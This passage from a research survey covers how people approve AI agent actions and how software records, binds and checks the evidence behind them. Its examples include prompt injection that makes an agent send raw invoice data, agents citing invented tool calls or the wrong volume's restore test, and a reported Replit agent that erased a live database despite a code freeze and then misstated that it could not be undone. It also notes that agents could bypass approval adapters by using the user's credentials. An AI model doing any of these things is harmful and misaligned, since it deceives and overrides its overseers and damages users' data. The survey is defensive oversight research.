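CORA improved the doctors' average because it was right in seven cases out of eight. When it was wrong, the doctors did worse with it than alone. The average doesn't show this, which matters because approvers exist mainly for the cases where the agent is wrong.

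The objection is even stronger than it appears from the average, because a doctor who accepted every answer from CORA would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more often than the doctors who used their own judgement. If all mistakes were equally serious, these doctors should have accepted every answer without judging it.

Wrong approvals and wrong refusals rarely do equal harm. By using their own judgement instead of copying CORA, the doctors avoided 31 of its errors but made 67 errors where it was right. Their judgement was still better than copying if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For archive-07, wrongly refusing the deletion means paying for some unused storage until someone asks again, while wrongly allowing it could destroy files that have no working backup.

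Rejecting some right answers to catch wrong ones gets harder to justify as agents improve. If an agent were right 99 times in 100 and people judged its answers as well as these doctors did, they would reject about 30 right answers for every wrong one they caught. Their review would be worthwhile for a permanent deletion that could do hundreds of times as much harm as a delay, but not for routine changes that anyone can undo. An approver who rejected fewer right answers without missing more wrong ones would be worth keeping for more of those decisions.

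## Experiments on display: which presentation of evidence helps people check it

The maze experiments suggest that people catch more of an AI's mistakes when checking takes less effort. An approval prompt could reduce that effort by showing the relevant records, so the engineer wouldn't have to open the logging system, the ticket and the backup history separately. Several research groups have built displays like this and tested them on people. Participants checked an agent's finished answer against its trace or sources in most of these experiments, and decided whether to allow or refuse a pending action in only one.

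### A permitted email with forbidden contents

That experiment appears in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which opens with an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has planted instructions in a note from one supplier. Following them, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. An approver who reads the request closely will find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is how the agent made the file.

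The researchers designed an approval screen for such cases, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, for example that the "attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that approving would send it to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded steps behind this statement, but still has to judge whether sending it would break the restriction.

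Separate software, not the agent, records each tool call with its arguments and effects. It also tracks every file's ancestors, which are the files it was made from, directly or indirectly. When the agent makes a file from other files, the new file inherits all their ancestors, even if the agent used only part of their contents. For example, if the agent copied the invoices to a temporary file and built report.csv from that, the invoices would still count as ancestors of report.csv.

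Knowing where a file's data came from isn't enough to judge the file, though. A legitimate file of totals is also built from the raw rows, since the agent has to add them up. An approver who refused every file "built from raw invoice rows" would therefore sometimes refuse the right one. The software has to track what the agent did to the rows as well as where they went.

Before a risky action, the software works out what the action would do and compares that with the user's restriction. It returns "unknown" if its record of the relevant history is incomplete, "violation" if the action would break the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. The separate "unknown" verdict means the software doesn't report an action as "allowed" when the record is incomplete.

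### The same requests on four screens

To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, which made 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's restriction. Twenty people used each of four displays, and the two most detailed displays contained identical facts:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
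|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log added, in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger: same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

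Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it as a ledger may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The evidence that the ledger saved time, about five seconds per decision, is slightly stronger.

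The ledger did not help when a violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. The numbers are small, but the history should be hardest to reconstruct from a log in these cases. The researchers suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

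The ledger's drawbacks look modest in the study because half of the requests were unsafe. Compared with the short description, the ledger led people to refuse 37 more unsafe requests and only 7 more harmless ones. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests than the short description. Approvers would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours reading. They would probably become less attentive too, because they would rarely see an unsafe request. Companies would therefore do better to use the ledger only for requests that could do serious damage.

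The experiment measures whether people notice a forbidden action when accurate records of its history are on the screen. It doesn't test whether they would catch an agent citing false evidence, because the agent cites none. The researchers don't report how often participants opened the recorded steps behind the ledger's statement.

### How often the ledger's software is right

The volunteers saw accurate statements of the consequences, but in practice the software has to work these out itself. The researchers tested the software without participants on 120 scripted points at which an agent was about to break a restriction. It flagged 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 matching harmless points, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

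It did slightly worse on violations that depended on earlier steps, catching 69 of 80. It caught 48 without the ancestry links and 16 without any accumulated history. Without the comparison with the user's restriction, it caught 30, and false alerts on harmless points rose from 5 to 15. A general warning about sensitive actions would therefore be a poor substitute for checking what this user had forbidden.

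The researchers also used the software as a gate that blocks both "violation" and "unknown" actions. Two small open-weight models carried out office tasks in a test environment containing planted instructions meant to mislead them. Without the gate, Llama-3.1-8B completed an unsafe action in 52 of 120 runs (43.3%), compared with 6 (5.0%) with it. For Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 58 to 7. The gate also reduced the number of harmless runs each model completed by four out of 120. Both models are far weaker than current agents, so the rates without the gate are a poor guide to today's risk.

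No person took part in these runs, so they leave open what an approver would add. The researchers propose sending people the "unknown" cases with a statement of what evidence is missing. There could be many such cases. When the software could see only part of what the agent did, it caught 51 of the 80 history-dependent violations, and blocking every "unknown" action cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. A company whose agents work through outside services might have similar gaps in its records.

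For archive-07, a record like this would show whether the agent had opened a restore-test result and that the result belonged to archive-01, but not that the owner had since reopened the ticket or that the log search had missed Dublin.

### Why a link is often not enough

Many agents already link to their sources, but people seldom follow the links. Ouyang and Narechania observed that students hovered over ChatGPT's references about twice as often as they clicked them, which suggests they preferred a quick preview to a new page. *When Should I Trust This?* cites an earlier study in which people engaged more with evidence that expanded inside the answer.

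A link can also open the wrong view. *HANSEL* gives the example of an agent that looks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on a rental website. The agent enters the location, applies a student filter and sorts by price. A link to the site may open its default page with none of these settings, so the user would have to repeat the search to check the agent's work.

A full trace records the whole search, including many steps that don't help someone check the answer. In 96 web tasks, the researchers marked by hand each step that someone would need to see to verify the answer. Agents took an average of 12.3 steps per task, of which 3.1 (about a quarter) were evidence. The rest included loading home pages, scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

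The researchers' tool uses an AI model to pick out the pages the agent relied on. It then reopens those pages live, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the relevant text. In the apartment example, the agent had searched Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user can see this in the location box and correct it there without losing the student filter or the sorting by price.

The same approach would suit the archive-07 request. A plain link to the logging system might open an empty search form, whereas a link that restored the agent's search would show the region set to Frankfurt, and the engineer could change it to include every region. The live ticket would show that the owner had reopened it. But a live page may differ from what the agent saw, so the engineer would also need a saved copy to tell whether the agent had misread the ticket or the ticket had since changed.

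The AI model that picks the pages makes mistakes. It selected 227 pages, of which 182 were among the 211 that the researchers had marked as evidence. So 80.2% of the pages it selected were evidence (precision), and it found 86.3% of the evidence pages (recall). About one in six highlighted passages was invalid, in some cases because the text came from a model's reasoning and did not appear on the page.

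The selection rules could also hide contrary evidence. The researchers instructed the model to drop abandoned plans and keep only the path that led to the agent's answer, which shortens the display. But if an agent had searched the Dublin log, found reads there, and then moved on to Frankfurt, the model might treat the Dublin search as an abandoned plan, and the engineer wouldn't see it.

### Faster checks by more confident people

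Fourteen people checked an agent's answers to eight web tasks, and half of the answers were wrong. The participants used the tool for four tasks and an ordinary display with source links for the other four. Both displays included the full trace. They had five minutes per task to submit the right answer, whether it was the agent's or their own.

Participants took an average of 130.4 seconds to reach a right answer with the tool and 167.7 seconds without it. They got 46 of 56 answers right with the tool (82.1%) and 42 of 56 without it (75.0%), a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without. The difference in their confidence was much clearer, averaging 4.82 on a 7-point scale without the tool and 6.05 with it.

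Accuracy may have improved so little partly because some participants trusted the evidence pages without examining them closely. Participants also did less independent work with the tool. They began by doing the task themselves on the web in 10 of the 42 tasks they solved with the ordinary display, but in none of the 46 they solved with the tool. Doing the task from scratch is slow, but it doesn't depend on which pages the agent chose.

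*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once using the ordinary trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right total. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

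The second study compared three shorter ways to present a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a brief text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized the agent's wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. They took nearly nine minutes per task with the checklist, compared with six and a half with the other two. Participants saw different tasks with each design, which may explain some of these differences.

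Many participants who accepted wrong answers wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart shows the plan but not how well the agent carried it out. Participants liked the checklist partly because, unlike the other two designs, it showed what the agent had failed to find. An approver would need that information to recognise selective evidence.

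In the third study, the researchers added a checklist to the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. They were right 77.1% of the time with the checklist and 72.9% without it.

That small gain came from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace, not from catching more errors. The published percentages and average ratings imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They caught errors faster with the checklist, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their mistake with the checklist, at 4.8 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.6. Each of those confidence averages covers only 11 judgements,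 so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this false confidence. They had filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the trace still got a check mark. The design made the agent's report easier to read but no more reliable. Marks like these can also discourage people from checking. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* took a high-confidence label to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

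The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids part of this problem because its facts come from separate software and it doesn't show approvers a verdict. Its statements can still be wrong, and its researchers haven't yet tested whether people would notice. They call for a study that gives approvers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

### More checking or only more confidence?

Better displays save time fairly reliably. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people took an average of 44.0 seconds to answer questions about coding agents' traces with a new visual display and 99.7 seconds with the agent's standard text log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a redesigned trace display cut the average time per question from 145 to 90 seconds for eight participants. Both experiments measured how well people could find and understand what an agent had done, but not whether they would refuse a bad request.

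Whether a faster check is also a good one depends on what replaces the original record. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a word search, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI. The researchers excluded articles for which people had opened too little of this material, so the results cover only what people do with evidence once they have opened it.

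The three groups had similar overall accuracy, at 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. But these figures, combined with how often each group accepted the AI's answers, imply that people accepted about 26% of wrong answers with the article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. The explanation group did well overall only because it also accepted nearly all of the right answers.

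Irons and colleagues had asked the AI to justify each answer, and told participants that a different AI would check it. A more balanced explanation might do less harm. People also seemed to do worse with the paragraphs than with the whole text when an answer drew on several parts of an article, although this difference could be due to chance.

The main results can be put side by side, though some of the times cover only correct judgements:

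| Displays compared | Time per item | Agent's errors caught | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log → consent ledger | 38.6 → 33.2 s | 68% → 76% | Better matched to accuracy |
| Source links → reopened pages | 167.7 → 130.4 s | 61% → 68% | 4.8 → 6.1 out of 7 |
| Ordinary trace → trace with checklist | 232.9 → 221.3 s | 54% → 54% | 4.2 → 4.6 out of 7 |
| Full article → matching paragraphs | 45.8 → 33.0 s | 74% → 81% | 4.1 → 4.2 out of 5 |
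| Full article → AI explanation | 45.8 → 25.4 s | 74% → 40% | 4.1 → 4.2 out of 5 |

All of these designs reduce a long record to the parts that seem to matter. The ledger, the reopened pages and the matching paragraphs show parts of the record and leave the judgement to the reader. People caught somewhat more errors with them than with the fuller or less organised alternatives, although none of the three gains is firmly established. The checklist and the AI explanation also include a judgement. People caught no more errors with the checklist and far fewer with the explanation. This pattern favours showing approvers records instead of verdicts, but it rests on a handful of experiments, most of them small. Confidence rose most with the reopened pages, so leaving out the verdict doesn't prevent overconfidence.

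These experiments provide less evidence on whether easier checking leads to more checking. People took about twice as long over each request with the ledger as with the short description, so they probably read at least some of the added history. In the test of reopened pages, participants looked at the evidence in every task, but they had been told to submit the right answer and a researcher was watching. In all of the experiments in the table, between 30% and 50% of items also contained errors. An approver at work has other things to do and usually sees sound requests, so they may ignore a good display as readily as a bad one.

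Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between feeling attentive, visibly checking, and checking in a way that reveals the fault. A display can improve the first two without improving the third, so approvers' opinions are a poor basis for choosing a display. In the test of reopened pages, participants' average rating of how well the display helped them identify problems rose from 2.6 to 4.0 out of 5, but they corrected only two more of the agent's 28 wrong answers.

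## Engineering designs: records and approvals the agent cannot rewrite

A display is only as reliable as the records behind it. The checklist that made people more confident without helping them catch more errors was based on the agent's own account of its work, including its mistakes. In the designs below, software outside the agent's control keeps the records, writes the approval prompt and checks the approval before anything runs. The published tests measure only this software, so they can show that a false citation has become easier to catch, but not that an approver would catch it.

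### Logging each tool call

In July 2025 a coding agent on the development platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although its user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. The agent then wrongly said that nobody could undo the damage. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, points out that the agent's own account was the only record of what had happened.

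The software around the model, called the runtime, carries out each tool call, so it can keep a record independent of the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a runtime that also writes a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few facts from the output, and hashes of the exact input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from content, and changing even one character of the content produces a different hash.

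The runtime signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. Software then compares the agent's claims with the receipts. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software flags the claim.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 sample answers, after inserting an error into two-thirds of them. The system caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound answers. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Agents' natural mistakes may be harder to detect than inserted ones. False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use. If one answer in 50 were bad, then at the same rates the system would correctly flag 182 of 10,000 answers and wrongly flag 392.

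For archive-07, an auditor could tell from the log that the agent invented the restore test, because no call returned one. The claim about the access log would pass, since the Frankfurt search found no reads. Because the runtime writes exactly one receipt per call, an auditor could also find a search that the agent ran but left out of its request. The log would not help the auditor find a search that the agent never ran.

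The signature has to cover everything people will rely on. Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published formula covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the time and the two hashes. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the count, and an auditor would notice only by recounting the original output. The system also uses the same key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check them can also forge them. That may be acceptable within a company, but an outside auditor would need a public-key signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of the private key can create.

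A company can't log the calls an agent makes on someone else's computers. If it uses another firm's web agent, it may see only the final answer. For such agents, Basu's system fetches each cited page again, and it caught 78.4% of invented sources.

### Saving what the agent read

A hash can prove that a copy of a page is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the page from it. The runtime therefore has to save the page itself, with its address and retrieval time, so that the engineer can compare the saved copy with the live version.

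*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that links each claim to one exact passage. The record identifies the passage by its source, version, position and hash. It also includes the claim's location in the agent's answer or action and a hash of the run's log. A final hash covers all of these.

When the researchers attached valid records to the wrong claims, a system that stored citations and logs separately detected 18% of the swaps, or 23% if the citation and log shared a run number. A system with the combined hash detected 99%. Across all kinds of swap tested, including swaps between runs and between versions of a source, the full system caught 1,275 of 1,280.

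These tests concern records that someone has altered or moved. They don't cover an agent that picks the wrong passage. If the agent cites the restore test for archive-01 to support a claim about archive-07, the runtime will record that citation accurately and every hash will match.

A hash also doesn't show that a source is true. On Monday the archive-07 ticket recorded that the team had moved its data, but two days later the owner found files that had never moved. A saved copy with a matching hash would prove that the agent had quoted the ticket correctly, even though the ticket was wrong.

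### Matching the claim to the passage

Software can easily check whether a quotation appears in a source, but checking a claim in the agent's own words is harder. The simplest rule that Hu and colleagues tried accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words appear in the cited passage. If an agent claims "the restore test of archive-07 passed on Monday" and cites a record that reads "the restore test of archive-01 passed on Monday", eight of the nine words match, counting the number as a separate word. The rule therefore accepts the claim, even though the record is about a different volume.

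The researchers tested this weakness directly. Their system rejected all 144 records that they had tampered with, but the word-matching rule accepted all 16 claims that they had written to share words with a passage that didn't support them. They then built a stricter rule that also looks for conflicts, and compared the two on 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. The published rates imply these counts:

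| Rule | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Half the words match | 62 of 192 (32%) | 22 of 192 (11%) |
| Stricter rule | 14 of 192 (7%) | 28 of 192 (15%) |

The stricter rule would save approvers from many bad citations, but it would also reject more claims that are sound, and approvers would have to look into those.

Matching works better when both the claim and the evidence have fixed fields. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes software that decides whether an agent may declare a task complete. Each required claim must point to the receipt of a successful call from the same task, and the receipt must match the required object, attribute and date. If "volume: archive-07" were a required field, the software would reject a receipt from a test of archive-01, however similar the two records looked. The software checks only the requirements people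 have written, so it won't check the volume's name if they forget to list it.

Claims that something is absent need particular care. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), such a claim includes a marker that identifies where to look, but the marker doesn't count as proof. The software runs the mechanical checks it can, and a successful check verifies a claim only if the claim states exactly the fact tested. A check could verify "The Frankfurt log contains no reads", but a person or an AI checker would have to judge "Archive-07 is unused" because it is an inference from the log.

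### A prompt that keeps the agent's words apart

Once the records exist, trusted software can write the approval prompt from them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an approval card that software generates from the tool call. The card's title lists every recipient, account, web address or file path that the action would affect, and the exact arguments appear below in a fixed format. The agent's explanation goes in a separate box, collapsed by default, with a label warning that the agent wrote it and it may be false.

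Kodathala and colleagues tested AI models as automated approvers and did not test people. The models caught 98% of bad requests when trusted software wrote the description, compared with 30% when the agent wrote it. With the software's descriptions, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones.

The card is meant to help approvers notice a bad action. It would show the engineer that the command deletes archive-07, but the three citations would still be in the agent's box. To help approvers check the evidence, the software would have to fill in more fields from the saved records, such as which regions the log search covered and which volume the restore test used. It could fill in another field by tracking which files a new file came from, as the consent ledger does.

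### The payments precedent

The approver must also know that the action they saw is the one that will run. European law has required this for online payments for years. The bank usually asks the payer for two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a phone, and generates an authentication code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, and the bank may accept each code only once. Banks must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

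The regulation doesn't require a specific technology. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the code doesn't have to be computed on the payer's own device. Companies that build agents could adopt the same rule without copying any bank's system.

Parts of the rule would need tightening for agents. For a batch of payments, the rule requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees, but doesn't mention how the total is divided among them. If a bank did only that minimum, a payer could approve €300 for each of three suppliers and the payments could go out as €800, €50 and €50. When an agent asks for one approval covering many actions, the binding should include every action.

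The regulation also lets banks skip the procedure for many payments, so that people don't have to confirm everything. The exemptions cover remote payments of up to €30, within limits on their number or total value per person, as well as payments to payees the payer has already put on a trusted list and payments that a risk analysis rates as safe. Banks that use the risk exemption must keep fraud below set rates and undergo yearly audits. Most standing rules for coding agents have no comparable condition. For example, if a developer allows all shell commands, the agent doesn't lose that permission after a certain number of mistakes.

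Payments also show that binding an approval to a specific action doesn't verify the reason for that action. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, European reports indicate that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into starting payments themselves instead of attacking the authentication process. The code then confirms exactly the payment the victim meant to make, even though the victim was deceived about the reason for it. Similarly, an approval tied to `delete-volume archive-07` would guarantee that the software deletes only that volume, but it wouldn't establish whether anyone still uses it.

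Lawmakers are revising these rules. Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR* reports that the new text keeps strong authentication, explains the exemptions in more detail and gives delegated authentication a clearer legal basis. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote when Berryman (2026) described the process a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks*.

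### Tying a code merge to its evidence

*Guarded Commits* extends binding from the action to the evidence the approver reviewed. Its main example is a coding agent that proposes a change to source files, tests and deployment settings. A reviewer reads the change, the test output, the results of automated code analysis and the repository's rules before the change enters the protected main version of the code.

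When the process starts, a separate program fixes the version of the approval policy and the state of the ledger, a record that software can add to but not delete from. The policy specifies what evidence the reviewer must see and what authority they need. The system saves a snapshot of that evidence. The reviewer may approve, edit or reject the change, and the ledger stores the decision with the reviewer's identity, the snapshot and a hash of the approved code.

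Another program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential that can merge the change. Before using it, the adapter checks four conditions. The steps that actually ran must include the required approval. The decision must belong to the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start. The code must match the approved hash. Finally, if the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, that shortcut must have been valid. Here is how the conditions would apply if something went wrong with the merge:

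| Event | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent edits a file after the approval | The hash no longer matches, so the adapter blocks the merge |
| The deployment settings need a security reviewer, but the run skipped that step | The required approval is missing, so the adapter blocks the merge |
| The system finds an old approval for the same change, but the test results now differ | The system can't reuse the approval and asks a person |
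| The agent calls the merge service directly | The call fails, because the agent has no credential |
| A bug report that the reviewer relied on turns out to be out of date | None of the four conditions covers this, so the merge goes ahead |

The snapshot preserves what the reviewer saw, which is useful for a later investigation. But the saved evidence can go out of date, and the adapter doesn't repeat the searches behind it.

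The researchers tested parts of the design. The program that checks whether a plan contains the right approvals made no mistakes on 999 synthetic plans, some of which lacked an approval or had the wrong kind. The researchers also converted 271,035 past decisions about code changes, Wikipedia translations and writing suggestions into the ledger's format. Replaying the record reproduced the same hash in all 252,386 cases where the original material was available.

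Based on the old decisions, the system would skip 0.9% of code reviews if it reused a decision only when the recorded context matched exactly. For writing suggestions, it would skip 72% of reviews, but about 38% of the reused decisions would differ from what the writer chose, perhaps because the recorded context leaves out something that mattered to the writer.

Automatic rules can go wrong more visibly. One rule let short, low-risk translations skip review if they passed automated checks. In about 63% of the additional cases that skipped review under this rule, its decision differed from the human editor's. These weren't necessarily all errors, since some editors may only have polished an adequate translation. The ledger recorded which rule made each decision, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreement to this one.

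This shows that the design can work, but the researchers didn't run it in a live system or compare it with existing approval tools. No reviewer used it either, so the tests don't show whether people would notice a dangerous change or examine the saved evidence.

### Expiry and rechecking

The lecture slides from UT Austin add a check on whether the facts behind an approval are still true. In their example, an agent prepares a make-up quiz for one student. The approval covers the exact course, quiz, student, opening and closing times, and a hash of the questions. It can be used once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before publishing, the software checks that the questions are the same, that the student hasn't already attempted the quiz, and that nobody has published it. If anything has changed, the software stops and prepares a new request.

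Making the approval expire would not, alone, help much with archive-07. If the owner has a 1% chance of reopening the ticket each day, a 15-minute limit would reduce the risk only from 4.4% to about 3.0%, because the evidence was already 73 hours old when the engineer approved the deletion. The software should therefore refresh the evidence when the engineer opens the prompt and check it again just before the deletion runs.

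Hu and colleagues tested whether their system detects changes to a source, and it rejected 99.5% of outdated passages. But many changes are harmless, so a system that cancelled the approval after every edit would often interrupt the engineer needlessly. Checking particular conditions, such as whether the ticket is closed, avoids most of these interruptions if someone has chosen the right ones to check.

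### The storage-volume request with records attached

With these parts combined, software could replace the archive-07 prompt with something like this:

For example, an approval request could show the action from the tool call, `delete-volume archive-07`, alongside the relevant records. The access log shows no reads in Frankfurt in the past 90 days, but the search did not cover Dublin, which can also read this volume. The ticket was closed when the agent read it on Monday at 10:00, but the owner reopened it on Wednesday at 16:00. There is no record of a restore test for archive-07. The request also includes the agent's explanation, marked as not verified, that archive-07 is unused and the backup passed a restore test on Monday.

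In the version of the story where the restore test ran on a different volume, the restore-test line would read "The cited record is for archive-01". Each line comes from a separate mechanism. The tool-call log shows that the search covered only Frankfurt, a live query shows that the owner has reopened the ticket, and a required field for the volume's name shows that the restore test was run on a different volume.

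The prompt mentions Dublin because the search was compared with an inventory of servers, which someone has to maintain. If the inventory omits Dublin, the prompt will too. Completeness can only be judged against a list, either of what the agent did or of what people decided it should do.

Suppose the engineer approves a corrected request on Thursday, after the owner has moved the remaining files and the Dublin job has stopped. The software would tie the approval to the exact command and to hashes of the evidence on the screen. Before the deletion on Friday night, it would check that the ticket was still closed and that nobody had read from or written to the volume since the approval. It would find the files that a colleague started storing there on Friday afternoon, and stop. Someone could still save a file between the check and the deletion, so the software should make the volume read-only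 before it checks.

Reading this prompt might take a minute, while opening every system takes fifteen to twenty-five. At $60 an hour, the cost of a check falls from at least $15 to $1. If a check catches 80% of bad evidence and a mistake costs $500, checking is worthwhile when at least one request in 400 has bad evidence, instead of one in 27. But approvers would have to read the prompt attentively, and the experiments on dangerous commands suggest they often don't.

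### What each mechanism can establish

In this table, "about this object" means the evidence concerns the thing the agent wants to act on, and "complete" means nothing relevant is missing.

| Mechanism | Exists | Unchanged | Current | About this object | Supports the claim | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls | Yes | Yes | No | If the call names it | No | For logged calls only |
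| Saved source with time and hash | Yes | Yes | Shows its age | No | No | No |
| Word match with a passage | Yes | No | No | No | Weakly | No |
| Required fields | Yes | No | If they include a date | Yes | For simple facts | Against a fixed list |
| Prompt written from the call | No | No | No | For the action only | No | No |
| Approval tied to action and evidence | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
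| Live check before execution | Yes | Yes | At that moment | If the query names it | No | No |

A company that can't adopt all of these mechanisms should choose according to the faults it expects. A log of tool calls is enough to catch many invented results, but it won't catch a real result for the wrong volume unless someone compares the names. Every mechanism in the table can work as designed even when the source is wrong. Basu's system gave some answers its highest rating, but 1.3% of the claims in them were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned incorrect data.

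### Existing provenance standards

Hu and colleagues say their design drew on several existing standards for provenance, the record of where something came from and what happened to it. The web standard PROV provides a common way to record which person or program produced a file and how. In-toto links the steps of building software to signed instructions. C2PA attaches signed statements of origin to images and other media. Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, lets outsiders verify that entries have only been added to a log, never changed or removed.

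These standards mostly describe whole files or steps in a process. An approver needs to know which sentence in a file supports which claim, so Hu and colleagues apply similar methods to individual passages. The standards could still help at the boundaries of an agent system. For example, a signed build record could show whether a test examined the version the agent wants to deploy. Such a record would have exposed the health check that an agent ran on the previous version.

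### Cost, privacy and adoption

The computing time is negligible compared with a person's time. Basu's checks add less than 15 milliseconds per answer, or 200 to 500 milliseconds if the software has to fetch pages again. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, verifying a record took about half a millisecond, while rerunning the whole task to confirm the result took 17 seconds. Most of the work is engineering. Somebody has to write an adapter for each tool, define which fields matter for each kind of action, and maintain the lists of required evidence.

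Complete records also create a privacy problem. Hu and colleagues warn that receipts can retain sensitive source content and identifying details, and they recommend access controls and limits on what companies store and for how long. The saved evidence for archive-07 would include the names of everyone whose job had read the volume. Keeping only hashes would reduce the exposure, but the engineer could no longer see what the agent had read. Short values are also easy to guess from their hashes. If a field can only be "open" or "closed", anyone can hash both words and see which matches, unless the software adds a secret random value before hashing.

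A ledger that nobody can erase conflicts with a duty to delete personal data. One compromise is to keep hashes in the permanent ledger and the documents in ordinary storage with a deletion date. After that date, an auditor needs a copy kept by someone else to confirm that the approver saw a particular document.

The greatest obstacle to adoption may be controlling who can use the credentials. *Guarded Commits* notes that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's credentials within reach, so an agent could bypass the adapter and act directly. Companies can prevent this by giving the adapter short-lived credentials for one action, blocking the agent's network access to the service, or running the agent in an isolated environment. Each of these measures limits the freedom that makes a coding agent convenient on a developer's own machine.

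None of the coding agents, policy checkers or workflow systems the paper compares meets all four of its conditions without extra work. Some nearly meet individual conditions, and a company that already uses a workflow system could add the missing checks. It would make sense to start with the few irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending money, because preventing one mistake could save enough to cover the cost of the engineering.

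## Automated checkers: testing an agent's claims before a person sees them

Saved records let an approver check an agent's claims, but someone still has to compare the two. Word matching works poorly on an agent's ordinary sentences, so several groups now use AI models for the comparison. Most of their checkers test an agent's evidence or its decisions, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer looks for dangerous actions. None of the tests below showed a checker's findings to an approver, so they don't measure what people would do with those findings.

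### From a report to a list of doubtful claims

A checker splits the agent's report into claims that can be true or false separately. It then searches the trace or records kept by other software for evidence about each claim. The record may support the claim, contradict it or leave it unresolved. The approver receives the contradicted and unresolved claims, ideally with the relevant lines of the record.

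If a checker made no mistakes and had only the agent's trace, it would treat the archive-07 request like this:

| Claim | What the trace contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No reads in the past 90 days | A search of the Frankfurt log that found none | Supported for Frankfurt, unresolved elsewhere |
| The owner confirmed in a ticket that the data has moved | The closed ticket, as the agent read it on Monday | Supported |
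| The backup passed a restore test (nobody ran one) | No call to the backup system | Unresolved |
| The backup passed a restore test (it ran on archive-01) | A test record that names archive-01 | Contradicted |

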